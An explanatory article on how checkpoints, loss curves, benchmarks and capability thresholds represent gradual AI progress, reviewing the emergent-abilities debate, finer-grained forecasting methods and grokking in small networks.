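# Checkpoints and capability thresholds as measures of gradual AI progress

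## What changes by degrees and what is measured in steps

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model at one point in its training. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. Developers, testers and governments use both to track the progress of large AI models, and both measure in steps something that mostly changes gradually. Training changes a model slightly, hundreds of thousands of times, but people see only a few saved copies, a release date, some test scores, and a judgment about whether the model has reached the threshold.

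A step in the record sometimes reflects a step in the model, but often it comes from how the model was measured. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how models are made.

### From raw text to a working model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It basically works by giving a probability to every token that might come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is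 not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training is the further training a model receives after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from model size alone.

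A developer can save a checkpoint at any point in training. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open account of the practice, documents six models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pre-training of the largest ran for 450,000 steps over 15.1 trillion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, some 1,800 in all, in case it had to go back to an earlier one. It later deleted most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps for evaluation. That left about 90, spaced around 168 billion tokens of training apart. Checkpoints exist for post-training too. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model's use of what it has learned, could follow the small open model OLMo 2 7B through fine-tuning and two later stages only because the model's developers had published a checkpoint after each.

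One name can cover several sets of weights. A snapshot is the particular version that somebody tested or put into service. In *K2-Horizon*, the headline scores of the two mid-sized small models on two benchmarks come from later checkpoints, which had extra training to counter a tendency to fall into repetitive loops. A release lets others download a model's weights or use it through an online interface. Deployment means putting a finished system to use, which a company can do internally well before any release.

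### The loss, and why it falls smoothly

During a run, engineers mostly watch the loss. For a language model this is the average error in predicting the next token:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared at position i. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 1.10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 3, the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes perplexity on held-out text (text set aside for measurement) as the company's main gauge of pre-training progress over the years.

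The loss formula explains much of the smoothness of the loss curve. If the probability of the right token goes from 1% to 2%, the loss on that token drops by 0.69, although the model would still nearly always guess something else. The formula also averages over a vast number of tokens, so a new skill that helps with one token in ten thousand barely changes the result. The curve is also smooth because each training step changes the weights only slightly.

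Training can go wrong even when the finished model's loss curve looks smooth. Near step 199,555 of its first phase, the loss of the largest K2 model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The engineers restarted from the last checkpoint but kept hitting the same problem, and got past it only by going back about 3,500 steps. Over the whole of pre-training, they went back further than the last checkpoint 40 times. Of the loss spikes in the first phase, 69% occurred in stretches of training that the team discarded, so the finished model's curve is smooth partly because those stretches are left out.

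The whole loss curve can shift between runs, or between phases of one run. When the K2 Team changed the mixture of training text, the loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the old phase to 1.10 at the start of the new one, then ended at 0.98. The higher final loss doesn't show that the model got worse, because the text was different, and the team warns that the two levels are not directly comparable. A change of method can also move the curve. Within one method, loss falls predictably as developers add computation; *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), written at Google DeepMind, cites work from 2020 that traced this relation over six orders of magnitude. But the paper also expects a radically new training technique to follow its own scaling curve, as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) did compared with its predecessor. The switch from one curve to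 the other may be a real jump.

Loss also misses some gains in capability. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers greatly improves what it can do but, as OpenAI concedes, doesn't improve its perplexity.

### Benchmarks and what they draw out

Benchmarks test what a model can do, using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking them. The K2 Team ran several on its largest model after each of four stages of "mid-training", a period of more selective training between the two main phases. The scores were 70.7, 78.0, 78.1 and 84.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 89.1, 89.1, 89.3 and 89.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. Progress across these four checkpoints therefore looks different depending on the benchmark, with two jumps separated by a stall on GPQA Diamond and almost no change on MMLU.

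A score also depends on how the model was tested. The elicitation gap, which can be large, is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better prompting, tools or further training could have drawn out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, showing that on certain tasks where the model acts by itself, changing the elicitation method affected results much more than changing the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own test result is therefore a lower bound, and also that capability is elicited and not intrinsic. The second claim seems too strong for tracking progress, because two checkpoints tested with the same prompts and tools can still differ, and that difference lies in the weights. But the argument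 does show that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability.

### Sampling, scoring and sorting

Three operations turn a slope into steps, and most published measurements of AI progress involve more than one.

Smooth growth can look like a jump when it is sampled at only five points spread over many orders of magnitude of computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses this problem, drawing on earlier studies of scaling. Sparse sampling can also misrepresent a temporary drop. At one checkpoint in the mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the examination above, fell by about 28 points, although the loss showed no spike. By the next tested checkpoint, the score had passed its old level. Someone who tested only the low checkpoint would have badly underrated the model, and someone who skipped it would have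 missed the drop.

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. A program that passes nine out of ten checks gets the same zero as one that doesn't start. This is one reason researchers dispute whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models actually emerge that way.

Sorting puts each score in a class, such as "below the threshold" or "above the threshold". Scores within a class then look alike, and two nearly equal scores on either side of the threshold look different in kind.

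### Twelve months of steady progress

Suppose the success rate of a developer's models on some dangerous task rises evenly from 10% to 90% over twelve months, or about 6.7 percentage points a month. The developer has set its threshold at 50% and tests four times.

| Month | Success rate | Rise since last test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | below |
| 5 | 43% | 33 points | below |
| 7 | 57% | 13 points | above |
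| 12 | 90% | 33 points | above |

The smallest change in the table flips the verdict. The 33-point rise from month 7 to month 12 doesn't affect it, although failures fell from 43 to 10 in every hundred attempts. Someone who read only the verdicts would think all of the year's change happened in the two months around the middle.

The timing and size of the reported change depend on the threshold and the test schedule. With a threshold of 40%, the model would have crossed it by month 5. If the testers had run tests only at the start and the end, the results would show one very large jump. Chance also affects the results, because each attempt either succeeds or fails and the success rate is an average over attempts. If the testers make 30 attempts at month 5, a model whose true success rate is 43% has about a 30% chance of scoring at least 50%.

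Test results also depend on elicitation, which is how well testers draw out what the model can do. Suppose better tools would have added ten points at every stage. The model's underlying ability would then have passed 50% at month 4½, and the reassuring verdict of month 5 would have been wrong when it was given.

### Gradual against what?

The success rate in that example rises evenly over time, but it may not rise evenly against other variables. Calling AI progress gradual therefore means little without saying what it is plotted against.

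Google DeepMind researchers assume that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but explicitly do not assume the same about calendar time. Their assumption allows for surprises on single tasks, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. They note that broad averages over many tasks have been fairly predictable, and that a leap from chance level to above 90% on one task is rare. The two such leaps they discuss both came with roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training computation, with no measurements in between.

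Computation has to be adjusted before it can serve as an axis, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines both how the computation needed for a fixed ability falls over time and how the ability achieved with a fixed amount of computation rises. Effective compute is a measure that includes this improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes an estimate that the computation language models need for a fixed ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that uses the same raw computation as one from two years earlier counts as eight times as large. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions effective compute as a way to capture progress that a rule written in raw computation would miss.

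It is a shaky estimate, though. Published figures for the yearly fall in the computation needed range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI. Computation for the largest runs has also grown about fourfold a year, or two doublings. With algorithmic improvements included, effective compute doubles between about 3.5 and 8 times a year, depending on which figure is used.

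Suppose an ability gains five points with every doubling of effective compute. At three and a half doublings a year, it gains about 17 points a year. If AI systems begin to do much of the research and the doublings come twice as fast, it gains 35 points a year, but a chart against effective compute shows the same straight line. The DeepMind researchers see a significant chance that automated research would bring a large jump in calendar time even while their assumption about inputs held. That assumption is therefore less reassuring than it sounds for people who have to write rules and install safeguards, because their work takes calendar time.

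A third axis is effect in the world. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, felt to him like an inflection point, where incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and much harder coding problems open up. He presents this as one user's impression, but it is plausible that gradual improvement can change use suddenly, since people adopt a method when it beats the one they have. For example, the results of written-out reasoning improve smoothly with model scale, but the method is only worth using above the scale where it overtakes direct answering.

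What a model can do in practice can jump even when its weights don't change. A DeepMind paper raises the concern that someone outside the laboratory could discover a new elicitation technique that works through ordinary online access. Users of deployed models would then suddenly have access to abilities that no safety test had covered.

### Why people use steps anyway

A developer either starts a training run or holds off, and either releases a model or withholds it. It can limit access to selected customers, but it still has to make a yes-or-no decision about each one. Acting on a success rate of 57% therefore requires a cutoff, and the argument for thresholds is that it is better to choose the cutoff before seeing the result.

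The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two reasons for setting thresholds in advance. Safeguards against severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, can take a long time to prepare, so those responsible need to know early what would trigger them. Without thresholds set in advance, decisions also become improvised and it is hard to hold anyone to them. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold. Computation thresholds are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk thresholds, such as a number of expected deaths, are the most closely related to what matters but are currently very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds fall between the two and have become the most common kind in the companies' safety policies.

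Capability thresholds are also moving from voluntary practice into law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces them from the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to the European Union's AI Act and a Californian statute. It cites a count by METR that found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. The thresholds differ in scope and precision, and outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed one because companies often rely on private tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine this among the questions still open.

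## Emergent abilities: how all-or-nothing scoring makes slow gains look sudden

Researchers noticed early that larger language models could do new things. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which had about ten times the parameters (weights) and training data of its predecessor and gained the ability to write long, coherent texts. In 2022 researchers turned this impression into a formal claim, with a name and a definition, and within a year others disputed it. The two sides mostly agree about the scores but disagree about whether the models changed suddenly or the scoring made a gradual change look sudden.

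### What BIG-bench and Wei and colleagues found

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, came out in June 2022. The same month, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results from it and other benchmarks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. As training computation increases, scores for such an ability stay at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. They call this change a phase transition, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

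One BIG-bench task asks for sums and differences of three-digit numbers and products of two-digit numbers. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters, while the score of Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, the broad exam that the K2 Team also used, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites Wei and colleagues' list of 137 emergent abilities.

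Word in Context tests whether a model understands which sense of a word is meant. GPT-3 and Chinchilla didn't beat guessing on it at any size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with 540 billion parameters and no major change to that design, so the earlier models' flat scores were poor evidence that the design couldn't work.

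But the charts have few points. In Wei and colleagues' table of models, Gopher goes from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, a 43-fold increase in computation, with no model in between. For Chinchilla, the gap in computation is about 66-fold. Both families' MMLU jumps fall in these gaps, where a steady climb would have looked the same.

The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design differences as likely reasons. Calling a task emergent takes some judgement because "near-random" has no exact boundary, so two of the co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and were surprised that a fairly low share of arithmetic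 tasks were.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the objection that steady small improvements can look like emergence when a task demands a long answer and gives credit only for an exact match. They checked this on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, by measuring the model's loss on the correct answers. In all six, the small models were getting better at the task as they got larger, because their loss fell even while their scores stayed flat.

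They still thought scoring was at best part of the explanation. Jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get slightly wrong, and under several measures that give partial credit. On the tasks that called for a written answer, the loss had an "elbow", a point where it began to fall faster, at about the scale where the score jumped.

### The probability of getting every token right

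The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a small mathematical model. They start from a smooth loss curve. Let N be the number of parameters in a model and suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so a larger N means a lower loss. Turning the loss formula of the last section around gives the probability p of getting one token right:

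p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This also rises smoothly, approaching 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long (L here stands for length, not loss) and that the test gives credit only if every token is right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L

A score that counts mistakes behaves differently. The token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, and it comes to roughly L × (1 − p). That is a straight line in p. For an answer of ten tokens the two scores look like this:

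| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.70 to 0.80 removes one mistake on average and adds about 8 points to the exact-match score. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes one more mistake and adds 24 points. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 removes only half a mistake but adds another 25 points. The effect grows with answer length, since a 1% relative improvement in p raises the exact-match score of an L-token answer by roughly L percent of its current value. It disappears when answers are one token long.

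The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. A model that fails to carry a digit in an addition may well get several neighbouring digits wrong together. When mistakes cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than p^L predicts for the same accuracy per token, and the curve is less steep. In the extreme case, where a model gets either everything right or everything wrong, exact match equals p. Real tasks lie between independence and this extreme, so the table probably exaggerates the steepness.

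Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A score on a 100-question test can't fall between 0 and 1%. With ten-token answers, a model that gets 50% of its tokens right has a true success rate of 0.1% and will score exactly zero on such a test about 91% of the time. A model that gets 60% of its tokens right has a true success rate of 0.6% and still has about a 55% chance of scoring zero. At 70%, that chance drops to about 6%. A chart of these three models could easily show scores of 0, 0 and 3%, and a reader would conclude that the first two can't do the task at all.

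The third cause Schaeffer and colleagues give is that researchers had tested too few large models. All three causes appeared in the simpler examples of the last section. The derivation also shows that together they are enough to produce a curve like the published ones from a loss that follows a single power law.

### Testing the explanation on GPT-3, BIG-bench and images

To test whether all-or-nothing scoring explains the published curves, Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest model, as earlier papers had reported. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They also kept the exact-match score but generated many more test questions, and found that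 every model in the family was above chance and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

The second result is stronger because it doesn't depend on changing the score. The small models could sometimes do the arithmetic, but earlier tests had been too small to detect this. The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker because it comes from only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The curve could bend undetected in the 26-fold gap between the last two.

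For other families they had to work from published results. BIG-bench has its own emergence score, roughly the total rise in performance across a family of models divided by the typical step between neighbouring models. If a task's score rises evenly over five models, it gets a 4. If the four steps are 1, 1, 1 and 37 points, it gets a 40. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list the count was 4 of 39, and two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

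The 92% is suggestive, but a metric that many tasks use will appear in many claims of emergence whether or not it is all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with LaMDA, whose outputs were public. LaMDA's scores had jumped on some tasks under the multiple choice grade metric, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

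They also answered the point about partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE, two of the measures that Wei and colleagues had used, compare the word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text, but small changes in accuracy can change both scores sharply. In simulations, raising the per-token error from 5% to 10% was enough to make ROUGE fall sharply. BLEU can give a perfect three-word answer a zero because it looks for matching four-word sequences. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence against the scoring explanation.

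In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got similar jumps with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a whole group of characters was right. A choice of score can therefore create a jump where none existed, but these experiments don't show whether it did so in each of the 137 cases.

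Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious about this in the paper than its reputation suggests. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their own claim covers only some of those previously reported. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about ten model families, some jumps would appear by chance (they put the number of combinations at about a million, though the figures multiply to 88,000). Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public. A Stanford HAI news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, quotes him as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and many readers mainly remembered the word "mirage".

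### When only the whole answer is useful

The most common objection to replacing all-or-nothing scoring with a smoother metric is that people need the whole answer to be correct. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, arguing that a smoother score is a poor guide to the exact-match rate that evaluators care about.

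All-or-nothing scores can reflect how useful a model is in practice. When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct ten-token answers rises from 11% to 60%, and a user would reasonably feel that the model had gone from useless to useful. The same applies to someone who wants a model to complete a dangerous task. If the task needs every step right, the steep curve is the one that matters for safety, and calling it a mirage would be a bad reason to worry less. But a steep rise in the score doesn't imply a sudden change inside the model, because gradual gains in accuracy per token can produce it.

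A second reply to the critics, which Wei makes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is that emergence is notable partly because the scaling curves of smaller models don't easily predict it. A commenter in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* made the related point that anyone can rescale a curve until it looks straight, or a straight line until it looks sudden. Rescaling results after they are in is quite different from forecasting them.

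A smooth per-token score doesn't automatically make exact-match results easy to forecast. Forecasting them requires extrapolating the per-token accuracy, p, to a larger model and then raising it to the power L, the number of tokens in the answer, which magnifies any error. For 100-token answers, a per-token accuracy of 0.990 gets 37% of answers entirely right, while 0.995 gets 61%. An error of half a percentage point in p therefore becomes an error of 24 points in the exact-match score.

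A deeper difficulty is that the formula p^L assumes a fixed string of tokens, which doesn't exist when a task has no single right answer. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the probability a model gives to one solution doesn't reveal how often it would find any solution. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason they can't, in general, calculate success rates from token probabilities. This limitation matters more for models that write out their reasoning first, since they can make a mistake, correct it and still reach the right result.

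### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing score and measured it much more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has the model attempt the same problem again and again, with some randomness in its answers, until it succeeds once or twice. The estimated success rate is then

success rate = r / K

where r is the number of successes they wait for and K is the number of attempts it took. They stop at about 100,000 attempts, so the method can pick up success rates near one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would read as zero. It works only where blind guessing has practically no chance. On a question with four options even a model that knows nothing succeeds a quarter of the time, and this noise swamps the small improvements.

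They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that success on several tasks follows a regular curve:

success rate ≈ exp(−c·N^−α)

Here c and α are positive constants fitted for each task. This has the same form as the p^L formula, and it implies that the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor with every doubling of model size. If the factor is 0.7 and the success rate starts at 3%, the next three doublings bring it to about 9%, 18% and 30%. A forecaster who knows the law can predict this rise, even though it looks sudden on an ordinary chart.

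They then fitted the curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted how the 2.4-billion-parameter model would do. The tasks were HumanEval (writing short programs), Date Understanding, and Emoji Movie (naming the film that a row of emojis stands for).

| Task and series | Actual success rate | Predicted | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
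| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% figure in the abstract is the best of the four results and is partly due to luck. For Emoji Movie, a simpler fit to the average over the whole test set was more accurate than the elaborate one. The extrapolation is also short, since the target model is only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit. Still, Emoji Movie was a standard example of an emergent ability, and a forecast within 19% is far better than none for a task that the model solves once in 400 tries.

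Even with finer measurement, some tasks improved faster than the law predicts. Among eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, five showed a gain per doubling that grew with model size. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, so the curves were incomplete. The result is tentative because each task had only 20 test questions.

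A task that requires many steps in a row can have a steep curve, but the chain of steps can't produce this kind of acceleration, though it is a popular explanation for sudden gains. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the law, the whole task improves more slowly than the law, because the easy steps supply the early gains and the hardest step then limits further gains. They propose instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for a task, and that a better one overtakes a worse one as the model grows. Curves built on that idea fit the data well, but Hu and colleagues describe their own check of it as superficial.

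### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

The best evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain why gains look sudden comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, up to 3 trillion tokens, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. A single run now supplies dozens of points, which fills in the gaps that weakened the earlier charts.

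Du and colleagues found that checkpoints with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever the size of the model. When they plotted the scores against computation instead, the three models no longer fell on one curve. This would help explain why thresholds in model size have been so unstable, since a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more text. They mention LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation.

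Second, scores on eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks that improved late are harder. A small test set can't explain the delay on MMLU. It has 14,042 questions, so chance moves a guesser's score by only about 0.4 percentage points, and even a small real improvement would have been visible. The question format doesn't seem to explain the delay either, because RACE has a similar multiple-choice format and improved from the start.

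To test the objection about discontinuous scores, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures: the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold of about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but this is misleading as support for Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at identifying the right answer. A model that puts 100% on option A for every question gets a score of 1.5, while one that always gives each of the four options 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore go from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability more evenly, and only a score below 0.75 shows that it has started to tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score fell below 0.75 only once the loss had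 passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which the jumps had vanished. If they are right about how those Brier scores were calculated, only the largest model did better than assigning equal probability to every option, and the smooth curve hid this late start. The loss on correct answers has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues had noticed that the model's probabilities for right and wrong options on three multiple-choice tasks moved together at first and separated only at the scale where the score began to rise. Smooth scores can therefore mislead too, by recording progress that has nothing to do with the task.

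This is good evidence for a late start on multiple-choice examinations, but the claim has limits. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so the flat stretch there may still be the p^L effect. They also say that performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the ability has a definite beginning but does not arrive all at once. The 2.2 figure, like the K2 losses, holds only for one text mixture and one way of splitting text into tokens. OpenAI's later attempt to tie capabilities to levels of perplexity faces the same problem of comparing losses across different texts.

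### Forecasting from scale, and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

If performance on a task stays at chance until a model reaches a certain loss, earlier scores show no trend to extrapolate. Du and colleagues draw this conclusion for tasks like MMLU, and it is the strongest surviving form of the claim that emergence is unpredictable. The claim applies to single tasks more than to general progress. Du and colleagues also cite Gadre and colleagues, who fitted a power law relating perplexity to average error over many language tasks. That result agrees with the Google DeepMind researchers' observation that broad averages have been fairly predictable. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but, as Hu and colleagues note, it didn't disclose the method and said that some abilities still couldn't be predicted.

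Low perplexity doesn't guarantee a particular skill either. Du and colleagues mention a study in which changing the training text weakened the link between perplexity and how well a model learned from examples in its prompt. A forecaster can therefore trust a curve more when the developer keeps the data and design fixed. Hu and Du and their colleagues did this within their own experiments, but developers usually don't from one generation of models to the next.

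Researchers haven't settled on one view. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea of a phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous", and counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper. That description seems too generous, since two co-authors had to apply the definition by eye to charts with gaps of more than fortyfold. The 2025 survey of emergent abilities is more balanced. It reports that the choice of metric may account for part of the effect, but also cites evidence of emergence under continuous metrics.

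Both sides are probably right about different tasks. On tasks with long answers scored by exact match, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden jump came mostly from the scoring and small test sets. On hard multiple-choice exams, improvement has a real starting point and is gradual after that. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that some abilities might actually appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

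In March 2026, Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group restated the derivation in its slides, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), and then questioned how far it reaches, since many capabilities that people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probability. The group also noted that phase transitions are common in mathematics. As links are added at random to a large network, the chance that it contains, say, five points all linked to one another goes from almost zero to almost one when the density of links passes a critical level. This change is sudden even though each added link is a small change and no scoring rule is involved. To find out whether anything similar happens in a neural network, researchers have to follow a single training run closely and track what changes inside the model.

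## Grokking and induction heads: abrupt changes inside a training run

A phase change is a change in what a model does, or how it does it, within a short stretch of training. Researchers described two clear examples in 2022. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to get new ones right. The other is the formation of induction heads, which help a language model continue patterns from earlier in the same text. Both changes are visible in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them.

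### Learning the rule long after memorising the examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 weights, to fill in tables of the results of operations on pairs of symbols. One such operation is division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96, like the hours on a clock). The network sees only arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that they stand for numbers. It trains on some of the entries and must predict the rest.

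The network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The loss on those unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone who tested a checkpoint from step 50,000 would have had good reason to stop the run.

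The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On one of the other tables, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to success by 40–50%. At that rate, a training set five percentage points smaller takes about six times as long. With larger training sets, the results on seen and unseen entries stayed closer together. For some operations, training never succeeded within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

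### Taking apart a network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes and when it learned to do so. Their main network had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. It started answering the other sums correctly after about 10,000 epochs.

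The network had learned to do addition by rotating around a circle. It turns each number a into the sine and cosine of an angle wₖ·a, where

wₖ = 2πk / 113

and k is a frequency, meaning the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a counts from 0 to 113. The network then combines the angles of a and b with standard trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

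score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five at equal weight, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

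To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's computation. Without the five frequencies the network did no better than guessing, and without the other 95% of frequencies it did slightly better than before. They then used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change before the visible leap and more smoothly. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, and the excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when only those five are removed. A rising excluded loss means the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on the circuit (the part of the network that does the rotating).

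| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The leap in test results comes during cleanup, after the network has built the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, so once it is complete, weight decay removes the memorised answers. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

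Flat test results are therefore poor evidence that nothing is changing inside a network. For 8,000 epochs the network was building the right method while its loss on new sums hardly changed. It would have failed an ordinary addition test at epoch 9,000, although most of the mechanism for adding was already in its weights.

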